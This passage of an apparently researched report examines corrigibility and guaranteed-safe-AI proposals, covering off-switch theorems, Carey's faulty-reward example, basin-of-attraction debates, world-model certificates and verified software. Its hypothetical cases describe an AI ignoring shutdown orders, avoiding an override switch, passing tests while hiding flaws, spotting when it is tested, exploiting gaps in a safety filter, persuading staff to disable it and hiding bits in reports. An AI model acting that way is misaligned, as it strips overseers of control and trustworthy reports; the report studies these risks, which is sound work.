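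*Dream-MPC* (2026) found little sign of exploitation in a standard task that involves swinging a two-part pendulum upright. Predicted and actual returns stayed close over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests this was because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. The paper adds that its models of other tasks may be less accurate.

Researchers have several remedies for errors in a learned world model. *HaWMPO* (2026) scores imagined experiences by how likely they are to be false, so that training can take this into account. The battle-game researchers retrained the model on the policy's latest real games. They also penalised the policy for moving far from the best version so far, and replaced that reference version only when a candidate won new real games. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through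 Video* (2026) explains that fresh data help because a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits, and its errors compound along the paths that the policy chooses.

Retraining on real games works because losing a game does almost no harm and everyone can see the loss. At the waterworks, the corresponding data would be real cases in which the engineer lost control. She might not notice that she had been deceived, and after a bad enough case nobody could retrain the AI. Developers could use simulated losses of control instead, but then the correction would depend on another model.

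### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure what people want might have a reason to let them correct it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a theorem. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot wants to maximise U and has three choices:

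- It can bypass the person and act at once, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, which yields U if the person allows the action and 0 if she switches the robot off.

Suppose the AI at the waterworks wants to flush a water main. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the flush is worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. If the AI acts at once, it expects 6 − 4 = 2. If it waits, an engineer who knows the value will allow the flush only if the value is positive, so the AI expects 0.6 × 10 = 6. It therefore expects to gain 4 by leaving her in control.

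Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this example. If the person decides rationally, the robot never loses by waiting. If the robot also considers both a good and a bad outcome possible, waiting is strictly better than the other two choices. This is because the person's decision gives the robot free information about U, and such information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

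If people make mistakes, the result depends on how uncertain the AI is. Suppose the engineer makes the wrong decision with probability p whether the flush is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10p, which is better than acting at once if p is below 40 per cent. If the AI is 95 per cent sure that the flush is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10p, so waiting is better only if p is below 5 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

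Their Theorem 2 covers a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|P(C)

where π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her information, and the second is the cost of being overruled as if by chance. As the robot learns more about what she wants, σ shrinks and so does the first term. With a person who makes mistakes, the incentive eventually becomes negative.

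Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then becomes less useful. It loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose among. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent the real uncertainty accurately, because too little uncertainty makes a robot hard to correct and too much makes it ineffective.

The theorem also assumes that the person knows at least as much as the robot about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that an AI assisting a perfectly rational person sometimes avoids shutdown even when both play optimally. For example, a sensor that only the AI can read might show that a flush is safe when the engineer's own gauge suggests danger. If the AI can't pass on the reading and waits for her decision, she will stop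 a useful action. Garber and colleagues also show that adding a limited communication channel can make the AI defer less often. In their game, avoiding shutdown in these cases is best for the person too, because both players share the same goal. But an AI with a faulty sensor could follow the same reasoning and avoid shutdown when the action is unsafe.

### How a wrong reward model voids the theorem

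Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left errors in the robot's own model to future work, and Carey (2017) examined them in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is.

In Carey's example, the system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and advises the system, which learns θ from her advice if its reward formula is correct. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the system calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. With that formula, the value is either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the system takes the risky action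 whatever she advises.

| θ | Reward formula | Probability | Best the person can get | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | correct | 45% | 2 | +0.90 |
| 1 | correct | 45% | 1 | +0.45 |
| 0 | sign error | 5% | 2 | +0.10 |
| 1 | sign error | 5% | −50 | −2.50 |

The average is −1.05, so the person would be better off without the system. An off switch doesn't help if the system decides for itself whether to obey. When the person orders a shutdown, the faulty system takes the order as more evidence about θ. It expects to gain from continuing whichever value θ has, so it continues.

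A hard-coded switch that overrides the system does help. The person can always advise the safe action and order a shutdown if the system does anything else. Her payoff is then 1 in the 90 per cent of cases where the formula is correct and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. But the faulty system will avoid the situations in which the switch works if it can, and she then faces the loss of 50 again.

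By the test introduced earlier for dynamics models, this error voids the guarantee, because the theorem requires the system's belief about the person's reward to be correct and provides no weaker bound if it is wrong. The size of the loss depends on the stakes, not on the size of the programming error. If the risky action could lose 5,000 instead of 50, the same missing minus sign would contribute −250 to the average.

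Carey also describes an error that a check on the model can't detect. Suppose the system obeys the person for a trial period and is supposed to become independent only if it predicts her choices well. She always chooses the better of two actions, but the system's model can't distinguish them, as with the hot and cold pans, and treats them as a single action. It therefore predicts her perfectly, passes the test, and then carries out the worse action every time. If the better action was to shut down, the system will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

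These constructed examples don't show how often real systems would have such faults. They do show that the theorem offers the least protection when the rest of the system is faulty, which is when people most need a switch. Carey wants a small, verified module that can override the system even if the system's reward formula, prior beliefs and list of actions contain large errors. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module. He thinks this could be feasible within CIRL. Nayebi, whose single-round game adapts the one by Garber and colleagues, moves in this direction by using a separate utility for access to the switch.

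*The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats Carey's criticism nearly a decade later. It also points out that the guarantee in Orseau and Armstrong's alternative is limited. They showed that repeated interruptions need not distort what an algorithm learns, but this holds only for some learning algorithms, and only in the limit of long training.

### The basin of attraction as a Lyapunov claim

Developers could tolerate errors in an AI's model of people if each version of the AI helped them build a more correctable one. Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, argues that this is likely. He agrees that a framework like CIRL can turn an AI and its overseer into adversaries if the AI infers the overseer's values even slightly wrongly. He proposes that the AI instead follow the overseer's short-term preferences, which include the preference that it shut down when someone presses the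 button.

Such an AI may begin with an inaccurate picture of those preferences, but even a rough picture is enough to predict that the overseer would want a more accurate one. The AI should therefore help to improve itself and prefer to build successors that share the overseer's preferences. Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a broad "basin of attraction", so developers only need to build an AI that is close enough to corrigible, and later versions will move closer.

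In control theory terms, this is a claim about a Lyapunov function. Let V be an AI's distance from being fully correctable. The claim is that each version inside the basin is followed by one with a lower V, until V reaches zero. To prove this, we would need to define V, model how each version gives rise to the next, and show that V falls for every version in the basin. Christiano writes of establishing corrigibility by induction, which resembles the step-by-step argument for a barrier certificate.

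His reasons for expecting V to fall are informal. He thinks it is fairly easy to predict whether people would object to a manipulative plan, and that AI systems will get better at this as they become more capable. He also expects plenty of evidence on this question before systems become dangerous. But he acknowledges that some small changes to an AI would take it out of the basin, so the task is to design systems whose likely successors stay inside. He sets aside the possibility that the AI's predictions fail in unfamiliar situations, for which he considers adversarial training, where developers search for failures and train against them, the most plausible answer.

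Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed a stricter version. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes that an AI's overriding objective should be to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. Almost any other goal gives an AI a reason to protect that goal from change. Harms argues that a nearly corrigible AI lacks this reason, so it will assist its developers rather than resist them. He also considers corrigibility a much simpler concept than human values, and therefore easier to instil through imperfect training.

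Harms has since withdrawn part of this case. He had proposed that the AI maximise a formula measuring how much power people have. The formula measures how well the outcome serves people when it responds to their actions, and subtracts a baseline. He later noticed that the baseline was calculated from cases in which people's actions match their actual values. An AI could raise its score by making the outcome of those cases as terrible as possible, because this would lower the baseline. Those are also the normal cases, since people's actions normally match their values. As far as he knows, none of the researchers who had read his work had noticed this problem.

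His other doubts concern V itself. A small change to a network's weights could cause a large change in its corrigibility. A system might also be almost perfectly correctable but of a type that can't improve any further. The next version would then need a completely different architecture, and the argument doesn't ensure that such a large step would land inside the basin. Harms still thinks corrigibility is the best target available. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, he notes that essentially nobody has tested the idea, with benchmarks, training runs or anything else. So there are no measurements of whether V falls from one version to the next.

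### What testing can't reveal

Harms's remaining confidence in step-by-step improvement weakened after conversations with Jeremy Gillen. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) compares the task to building a new type of cargo ship. The builders can test it only on a lake, but it has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The lake tests quickly reveal leaks and poor handling. Once the builders fix these, further tests reveal no problems, but the ship may still break up in a storm.

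Shipbuilders can manage this because they know how the ocean differs from the lake. They estimate the greatest stress waves could cause, calculate how strong each part must be, and test the parts one at a time. They base their safety margins on this theory as well as on results from the lake. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm is the situation after it has helped with many large research projects, improved itself and thought at length about its own goals. Gillen thinks nobody has a theory of how these changes affect an AI's goals. For example, an AI might defer to people out of habit, then stop after examining the habit. It might also have a wish it never considers until it can fulfil it.

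Gillen argues that testing removes only the flaws that tests can reveal. Suppose V starts at 1.0, with 0.8 from detectable flaws and 0.2 from hidden ones, and each new version has half as many detectable flaws as the last. Gillen is also concerned that training may teach the AI to pass the test without removing the flaw that caused it to fail. The final column includes this effect by assuming that a quarter of the apparent repairs only hide the flaw.

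| Version | Detectable flaws | V if all repairs are real | V if a quarter only hide the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

V falls with each version until the tests have nothing left to find, but it never reaches zero. Over the first six versions, the developers see their test results improve by 97 per cent. Christiano's argument could fill this gap between the test results and V if the AI pointed out its own hidden flaws. Gillen replies that for the most important changes in conditions, the AI, like the researchers, can only speculate about what it will want later.

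*The Veto Variable* describes another mechanism, in which training rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown, so that corrigibility becomes stable. If developers could measure V correctly, they could train against it directly, and V would fall for the same reason any training error does. Real training rewards only the deference that people can observe, which corresponds to the second column of the table.

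Gillen considers several other ways to reveal hidden flaws. Developers could introduce the change in conditions gradually and test throughout, but a very capable AI may know when it is being tested. They could read the AI's written reasoning, but a wish the AI hasn't yet discovered won't appear there. He agrees that better tools for inspecting networks would improve the chances somewhat, but he still thinks this route is almost certain to fail. He bases this estimate on working through many possible hidden flaws in detail. He admits that the exercise can exaggerate the risk, because anyone who sets out to imagine flaws will also come up with implausible ones.

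One commenter asks why there couldn't be a middle stage in which the AI is starting to change and reports it. Gillen accepts that this is possible but thinks most of the changes would be abrupt, since people who realise that a habit works against them usually realise it suddenly. Another commenter objects that people often keep habits for years after rejecting them, and that those who lose their religious faith tend to do so in stages. Gillen calls the loss of faith a decent analogy, with the developers like a pastor who tries to notice doubts early and redirect them, which sometimes works. He adds that people often don't know that they are about to change their minds.

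This exchange weakens Gillen's conclusion more than he allows. If many changes are gradual, slow deployment with regular checks would make some hidden flaws detectable. How many is an empirical question that an analogy with human habits can't answer. But anyone who wants to use the basin as a guarantee still has the burden of proof, because the guarantee requires every important flaw to become detectable in time.

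A third commenter defends the idea that uncertainty keeps an AI correctable. The commenter argues that if a confident AI receives evidence that should have had only a one-in-a-billion chance, it ought to look for an explanation it hasn't yet considered. Gillen answers that such an AI stops deferring after enough updates. The commenter accepts this, because by then the AI would understand what people want at least as well as they could explain it. That would be reasonable for an AI whose model is sound. But Carey's faulty system would also stop deferring, and it would not look for a sign error in its own reward formula unless its designers had allowed it to consider that possibility.

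Harms and Gillen summarise their positions in *AI corrigibility debate*, a recorded discussion. Harms thinks that focusing on corrigibility is the most plausible way to build superintelligent AI without losing control of it. Gillen doubts that this focus would lead to better behaviour if developers had to succeed on an early attempt.

Both measure how far the AI is from correctability, but the overseers change too. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) argues that an AI and its overseer together form an agent whose preferences may be distorted. For instance, the overseer might prefer advisers who never contradict her. An AI that faithfully follows her preferences would then preserve the distortion, even if its own V were zero. The pair would end up with good values only if there were a second basin around human values. But that basin would also help an AI that tried to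 learn human values directly, so corrigibility would lose some of its advantage.

One commenter defends corrigibility because it at least avoids making mistaken preferences permanent, which an AI acting on its best guess about human values might do. Another describes people and AI as a feedback system that could settle into any of several stable states, each reached through steps that seemed reasonable to the people alive at the time. If the waterworks has two stable outcomes, one in which the engineer inspects the AI's reports and one in which she has happily stopped reading them, each could have a valid Lyapunov function.

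## Is what remains the alignment problem?

To certify an advanced AI, someone would have to write a safe set that covers its influence on people and build a model that predicts how people respond. Sceptics often object that this is just the alignment problem again, meaning the problem of building AI systems that want what people want. The objection can mean any of three things:

- The guarantee is conditional. It holds only if the safe set and the model are good enough.
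- For an advanced AI, supplying a good enough safe set and model is as hard as alignment.
- Supplying them is the same problem as alignment, so a solution to either would also solve the other.

Hardly anyone disputes that the guarantee is conditional. The claim that what remains is as hard as the alignment problem is more controversial, and it could be true even if the two problems are different.

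### The argument in full

To show that the problems are the same, a sceptic needs five premises:

1. A certificate protects people only if its failure set includes every harm that matters and its model allows for everything the real system can do.
2. An advanced AI can affect almost anything, so its failure set and model have to cover almost everything.
3. Nobody can describe every harm without describing what people value.
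4. A good enough model of people and institutions would have to be about as capable as the AI itself, so people would have the same trouble trusting it.
5. Anyone who had such a failure set and model could build an aligned AI, and anyone who had an aligned AI could get both from it.

The car on the wet road illustrates the first premise. The others are harder to judge, and supporters and critics of guaranteed safe AI have argued about them most. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses this name for any approach that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to produce a quantitative guarantee. The specification serves as the failure set, and the verifier checks the AI against it. The paper ranks the methods of building each component by how much safety each method would provide if it worked.

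| Component | Low on the scale | High on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| World model | a black-box simulator that learned from data | a model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | judges who go by their intuitions | a complete encoding of everything people might want in any situation |
| Verifier | improvised tests | a proof short enough for people to read and check |

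The highest level of specification would require a full account of human values, as the third premise claims, but Dalrymple and colleagues don't think every application needs that level. They also allow designers to mix levels, for example by modelling sensors rigorously and people roughly.

### The critics' case

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular open-source tool for testing software, likes formal verification. But in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that some AI safety researchers claim too much for it. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. Guaranteed safe AI avoids this by checking the AI against a world model, but he objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because he would still need convincing that the world model matches the world.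 He would rather list the threats directly and ask why each one would or wouldn't be a problem.

This is the relocation claim, and it also applies to his alternative, because a list of threats is a rough version of a failure set. A proof can still add information that the list lacks. For example, "the car hits an obstacle" is an obvious threat, but the certificate also gives the distance at which the car has to brake.

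Hatfield-Dodds has a stronger case on biology. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed requiring a proof that each DNA sequence a machine makes to order is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

Andrew Dickson makes a similar case in his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He writes that NASA had a guarantee that the software of its Perseverance lander would run as designed, but no proof that the lander would land safely on Mars. He argues that a proof about the physical world would also need detailed data on its present state, and that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body, molecule by molecule. If nobody can guarantee that a drone will never hurt anyone, he thinks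 there is even less hope of guaranteeing that we won't lose control of AI. He expects AI to help find proofs, but considers modelling and specification the harder part.

### The reply: rough models and narrow tasks

Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme in this field, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that the guarantees are about a model but says the model can be vague as long as it is right. For example, if a model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, engineers can rely on that without knowing the exact temperature or every detail of the starting conditions.

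Her answer on viruses follows the same principle. Predicting how often a patient will cough would take an impossible amount of data. She argues that showing a virus can't infect humans only requires comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and checking that no pair would let the virus in. The test is conservative, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

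This is a much easier problem than simulating a body, though Ammann admits that the full system she has in mind is beyond current capabilities. The scope has also narrowed. The failure set now contains only human infection, so a virus that destroys wheat would pass the test. A regulator could add harm to wheat, rice, and bees, but each addition would require modelling different biology. The test can be valuable even if the list is never complete, but passing it no longer proves that a sequence is safe.

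People are harder to model than proteins. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would itself be a general AI. This supports the fourth premise for accurate models. Dalrymple and colleagues propose instead that the model list a range of possible behaviours for each person and that the verifier check all of them. As the example of the child with the metal bowl showed, the range can easily become so wide that no action passes.

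The method works better for crowds than for individuals. If a million households each use 1 kilowatt on average, with independent variations of about 1 kilowatt, their total varies by only about 0.1 per cent. An electricity company can predict demand without knowing about any particular household, as long as it allows for events that affect many households at once, such as half-time in a big football match, when many people put the kettle on. Ammann considers guaranteed safe AI less suitable where the outcome depends on individuals, and unpromising for chatbots. She recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

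Both texts also defend world models in general. One argument is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because other people can test an assumption once it's written down, but writing it down doesn't make it more likely to be true.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can predict the world well enough to carry out a dangerous plan, then a good enough world model must be possible. That doesn't follow, because the AI's model may be unreadable, as in the problem of the diamond in the vault. The AI also needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a certificate has to cover every plan the AI might choose.

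Another answer is for designers to certify an AI for only a short period, because the guarantee weakens with each step, and to shut it down unless they can certify it again. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1 per cent, this lower bound is about 90 per cent for 100 steps and 37 per cent for 1,000. Ammann also recommends a runtime monitor with a backup controller, though the alarm may come too late, as it did for the braking car.

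The defenders therefore reject the second premise, that the safe set and model have to cover almost everything. Ammann says that guaranteed safe AI isn't a solution to "ambitious alignment". She wants to contain systems that could be dangerous to deal with directly but can't yet discover and exploit new physical principles. She also wants to get useful work out of them through many narrow applications.

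Hatfield-Dodds doubts that a narrow AI would stay narrow. Once a company releases an AI that only answers questions, someone will ask it for the best next action, have a robot carry it out, and repeat. This is a good objection to relying on narrow AI to keep the world safe, but it doesn't affect a certificate for one installation, which applies only as long as the AI has no other connections.

### A bound on harm when nobody knows the true model

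Designers who can't tell which world model is right could consider many at once. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) start with a set of theories of the world, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. Always relying on the theory that predicts the most harm would never underestimate the risk, but it would block every action if one theory predicted that everything was dangerous. Bengio and colleagues therefore weight the theories by how well they fit the data.

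The system gives each theory a prior, which is its probability before any data arrive, and updates it with each observation to get a posterior. It then lists the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total, which is the sum of the posteriors down to and including that theory. Finally, it takes the highest risk that any of the remaining theories predicts. Suppose there are four theories about an action:

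| Theory | Posterior | Share of running total | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 2% |
| C | 8% | 8% | 40% |
| D | 2% | 2% | 90% |

The average prediction, weighted by the posteriors, is about 6 per cent. With α at 5 per cent, the system drops theory D and puts the risk at 40 per cent. With α at 1 per cent, it keeps D and puts the risk at 90 per cent.

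Their Proposition 4.5 states that if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds this figure. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 10 per cent and δ is 5 per cent, so α must be below 0.5 per cent. The proof uses a supermartingale, like the bound for the drone in random gusts:

1. One divided by the posterior of the true theory is a supermartingale, so on average it doesn't rise as data arrive.
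2. It starts at 10, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 10/200, or 5 per cent.
3. With a probability of at least 95 per cent, the posterior of the true theory therefore always stays above 0.5 per cent.
4. The running total is never more than 100 per cent, so the true theory always passes the test and stays on the list.
5. The highest prediction on the list is then at least as high as the true theory's.

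An optimiser could exploit the bound from the brake tests but not this one, because this one holds for every action at every step if the true theory stays on the list. But the guarantee requires exact calculation, which is impossible for realistic sets of theories. Bengio and colleagues plan to use neural networks to approximate the figures, and ask how to prevent the agent from learning to exploit errors in the approximation.

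The method was tested on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm pays a random reward, and the machine explodes if a reward is too high. There are 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at first, so a guarantee with a δ of 5 per cent requires an α below 0.00005. With α close to zero, the filter rejected almost every action, which made it safe but nearly useless. With α close to 1, it let through so many dangerous actions that the machine often exploded. With α between these extremes, it performed about as well as a filter that uses the average prediction.

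Bengio and colleagues also included a filter that uses the true risk of each action. With a limit of 10 per cent per action, explosions were still common. If each of the 25 actions in a run carried a 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one explosion would be about 93 per cent.

The method partly addresses the problem of false sensor readings. As long as the sensors work, a theory that predicts when harm occurs fits the data as well as one that predicts when the sensors record harm. A system that considered only the more probable theory might therefore choose the wrong one. With a small enough α, a system using the method very probably keeps considering both until the sensors first fail. If the theory about real harm also treats tampering with the sensors as harmful, the system can reject the first attempt.

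All this depends on the true theory having a prior above zero, so the designers' collection has to contain it. The researchers made sure that it did for the gambling machine. If the collection describes only what happens inside the waterworks, no amount of data will add a theory about the copy of the AI on a rented server. The size of the true theory's prior also matters. If it is one in a million, α has to be below 0.00000005, and the list may then include many absurd theories that predict disaster. Bengio and colleagues consider limiting this excessive caution an open problem.

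The developer doesn't have to write a failure set, but somebody has to supply data that contain information about harm, and the paper leaves that to future work. So this method also moves the difficulty, into the collection of theories, the priors and the harm data. The designers no longer need to know which theory is right, only to include it. That helps a great deal when the theories describe a machine with ten arms, but including the right theory of a society may not be much easier than identifying it.

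### Where bugs remained in verified software

Software provides the best record of what happens when engineers prove most of a system correct and have to trust the rest. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a project by the US defence research agency DARPA to protect vehicles from hackers. At the start, professional hackers took over a small quadcopter in flight. Engineers then rewrote much of its software and proved, among other things, that it ignores any message without the right credentials. Even with the complete source code and six weeks, the hackers couldn't break in again.

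In the next phase, the engineers added an unverified camera program and isolated it with seL4, an operating-system core that other researchers had proved correct. This time, the hackers started with full control of the camera program's part of the computer. They destroyed the program during a flight but couldn't get out of that part or disturb the flying. The proof behind seL4 covers any code that runs there, regardless of who wrote it or why. A filter around an AI should work the same way, but the aircraft didn't need the camera program to fly. If a pilot had been steering by its pictures, the hackers could have misled the pilot without escaping.

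Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs had limits. The proofs assumed that the hardware worked and that attackers couldn't touch the vehicle, and radio jamming could still cut it off from its operator. It also took eleven person-years to prove the 10,000 lines of seL4 correct, compared with two to write them.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three formally verified research prototypes that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs that remained after the proofs.

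| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | a server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | an interruption could make the tool accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | one didn't rule out carrying out the same request twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | none |

The researchers spent more than eight months looking specifically for errors in the verified protocols. They found that such errors are common in similar systems without proofs, even mature ones. All 16 bugs in the verified systems involved a false assumption outside the proof. One system, for example, used algorithms that assume a reliable network, but its messages could arrive twice, so an old update could overwrite a newer one.

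*Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, a blog post by the software testing company Antithesis, describes a related problem with Raft, a protocol that one of the three prototypes uses. Raft has a formal specification, but programmers still made mistakes when they turned it into code. This is weaker evidence because nobody had verified the programs themselves.

So the difficulty did move, and that helped. The three prototypes contain about 108,000 lines of code, but the bugs were concentrated in parts that typically have only a few hundred. This let Fonseca and colleagues build a testing tool for those parts, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Three systems are a small sample, and the researchers might have missed bugs elsewhere, such as in the operating system.

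Relocation was useful in this case for two reasons. First, the remaining assumptions were few, and engineers could test them, because a network can lose, repeat or delay a message but can't do much else. Second, the proofs were about whether the software does its own job. A certificate for an advanced AI requires something much closer to a proof that a program never harms any other system, which would have to describe every system the program could reach and everything that might go wrong in each.

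### ARIA's change of course

Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt in this report to put these ideas into practice. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

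The plan included a team that would train specialised AI systems to do the modelling and proving, but ARIA cancelled this strand shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explains why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway.

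In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million moved from this strand to open-source tools for modelling and verification. She adds that the programme changed direction partly because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that it now concentrates on making society more resilient.

Its first area of application is cybersecurity. Ammann argues that AI is making attacks more dangerous, but could also reduce the labour that made earlier proofs expensive. She cites HACMS as evidence that verified software can withstand attack. Dalrymple had pointed out that results come faster in information technology than in other fields. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

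These reasons don't include a finding that the physical world is impossible to model, and the thesis still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. But the programme now begins where safe sets and models are easiest to write. A verified firewall protects a waterworks from attackers, including AI systems, but doesn't certify the behaviour of an AI that runs the pumps.

Ammann also makes a version of the relocation claim in the thesis. As AI systems produce more of the proofs, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She gives this as a reason to help people examine the specs and assumptions, and the programme funds tools that point out hidden assumptions and unusual cases. It also funds research on how the people affected can help decide which risks are acceptable.

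### A power-grid controller

The premises about the scope of AI are easiest to test on particular systems. Suppose an AI decides which power stations run on a European electricity grid. The grid's frequency should be close to 50 hertz, and the failure set contains every state in which it is below 49. If a large station fails, the frequency starts to fall, but more slowly when the heavy spinning generators store more energy. Suppose batteries can replace the lost power after two seconds. In a simple model, the frequency will by then have fallen by 50P/E hertz, where P is the lost power in gigawatts and E is the stored energy in gigawatt-seconds. The certificate is

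h = f − 50P/E − 49

where f is the present frequency. It has the same form as the car's, with the batteries as the evasive manoeuvre.

If the largest loss the engineers allow for is 1.5 gigawatts and E is 150, that loss could lower the frequency by half a hertz, so h is 0.5 at the normal frequency. On a windy night, the AI proposes to switch off gas-fired stations, which would reduce E to 60. The frequency would still be a normal 50 hertz, but h would be −0.25. The filter therefore lets the AI reduce E only to 75.

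The filter works the same way whether the AI's goal is to save money or to cause a blackout. The engineers need a frequency limit, a maximum loss and a battery delay, but they don't need a theory of the AI's motives or a complete account of human values. Regulators may also have to decide which districts lose power first in a shortage, which is a moral question but a limited one.

The model can still be wrong. If two stations fail together and the grid loses 3 gigawatts, the frequency falls by 2 hertz when E is 75. The formula also leaves out overloaded power lines. A hostile AI could look for a plan that keeps h above zero while overloading a line, so its motives matter wherever the model has gaps. Engineers can add the lines to the model, because they know from long experience what causes blackouts. They also have to ensure the AI can only propose settings. If it can write to the staff,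 it might persuade someone to switch the filter off, and the model would have to include that person.

The designers made the second premise false for this controller. Supplying the safe set and the model is demanding engineering, but it is clearly easier than alignment.

### An open-ended research agent

Suppose a company gives an AI agent a laboratory, computers and internet access, and asks it to invent a better battery. A certificate can cover part of this work by limiting the temperature and pressure of each experiment, the chemicals the agent may order and the websites it may visit.

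The agent's discoveries are much harder for a certificate to cover. The danger of a new material may depend on facts nobody knows yet, and the harm from a published method depends on who reads it and what they do with it years later. In a reply to the critics, Ammann recommends guaranteed safe AI for areas with a solid scientific understanding, and includes research processes among them. That makes sense for scheduling experiments or controlling equipment, but open-ended research deals with things that are not yet well understood.

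The company could instead restrict what comes out of the laboratory. Ammann suggests asking for a proof that the agent's answer is correct and the only correct one. The agent can then either give that answer or decline, so it can hide at most one bit of information in its choice. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, it could hide 10 bits, and in a thousand-word report it could hide thousands. This method limits secret messages but doesn't make the answer itself safe. If the best material for the battery is also an easily made poison, the proof of uniqueness won't show that.

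The company would want the agent to notice the poison and warn people, even though no one had put poisoning in the failure set. The agent would need good motives to do that, and a filter can't provide them.

### Are the problems the same?

The two examples show what each approach needs and what happens when something is missing.

| | External filter | Aligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Motives | may be unknown or hostile | have to stay good in new situations |
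| Description of harm | people have to supply it in advance | the agent can use what it has learned, and ask |
| Model of the world | has to allow for whatever happens, and people need grounds to trust it | may be unreadable |
| Gap in the description or model | a hostile agent may look for it | the agent has a reason to report it |

The final premise, that a solution to either problem would supply the other, is mostly false. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an AI may fail to adopt the right goals even if its designers specify them correctly. A filter with a perfect safe set and world model would contain such an AI without changing its goals. Conversely, an aligned agent might avoid harm by using knowledge in its network that nobody can read. The agent could help write a failure set, but people would still have to check the result or trust the agent.

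The two problems are most alike when the safe set has to cover every harm and the model has to cover the whole world. Anyone who had both could build a planner that searches the model for acceptable actions, and would have little need to train an AI to have good motives. Carey and Everitt made the same point about a person's true utility function. The claim about difficulty is therefore convincing for an AI of unlimited scope. Building the filter may even be harder than aligning the AI, because the filter needs an explicit description of things an aligned agent could know without being able to explain them.

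Most systems fall between the grid controller and an AI of unlimited scope, and for these, good motives and a tight filter can partly replace each other. Developers depend less on the agent's motives when the filter is tighter. Better motives also make it less important that the failure set is complete, because the agent isn't looking for gaps in it.

Ammann acknowledges one way in which certificates themselves depend on alignment. The programme assumes that AI can do much of the modelling and proving without being trusted blindly, but how much it can do "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". A checking program can reject a false proof from a hostile AI, but if the same AI leaves one kind of harm out of the specification it drafts, a person has to notice the omission.
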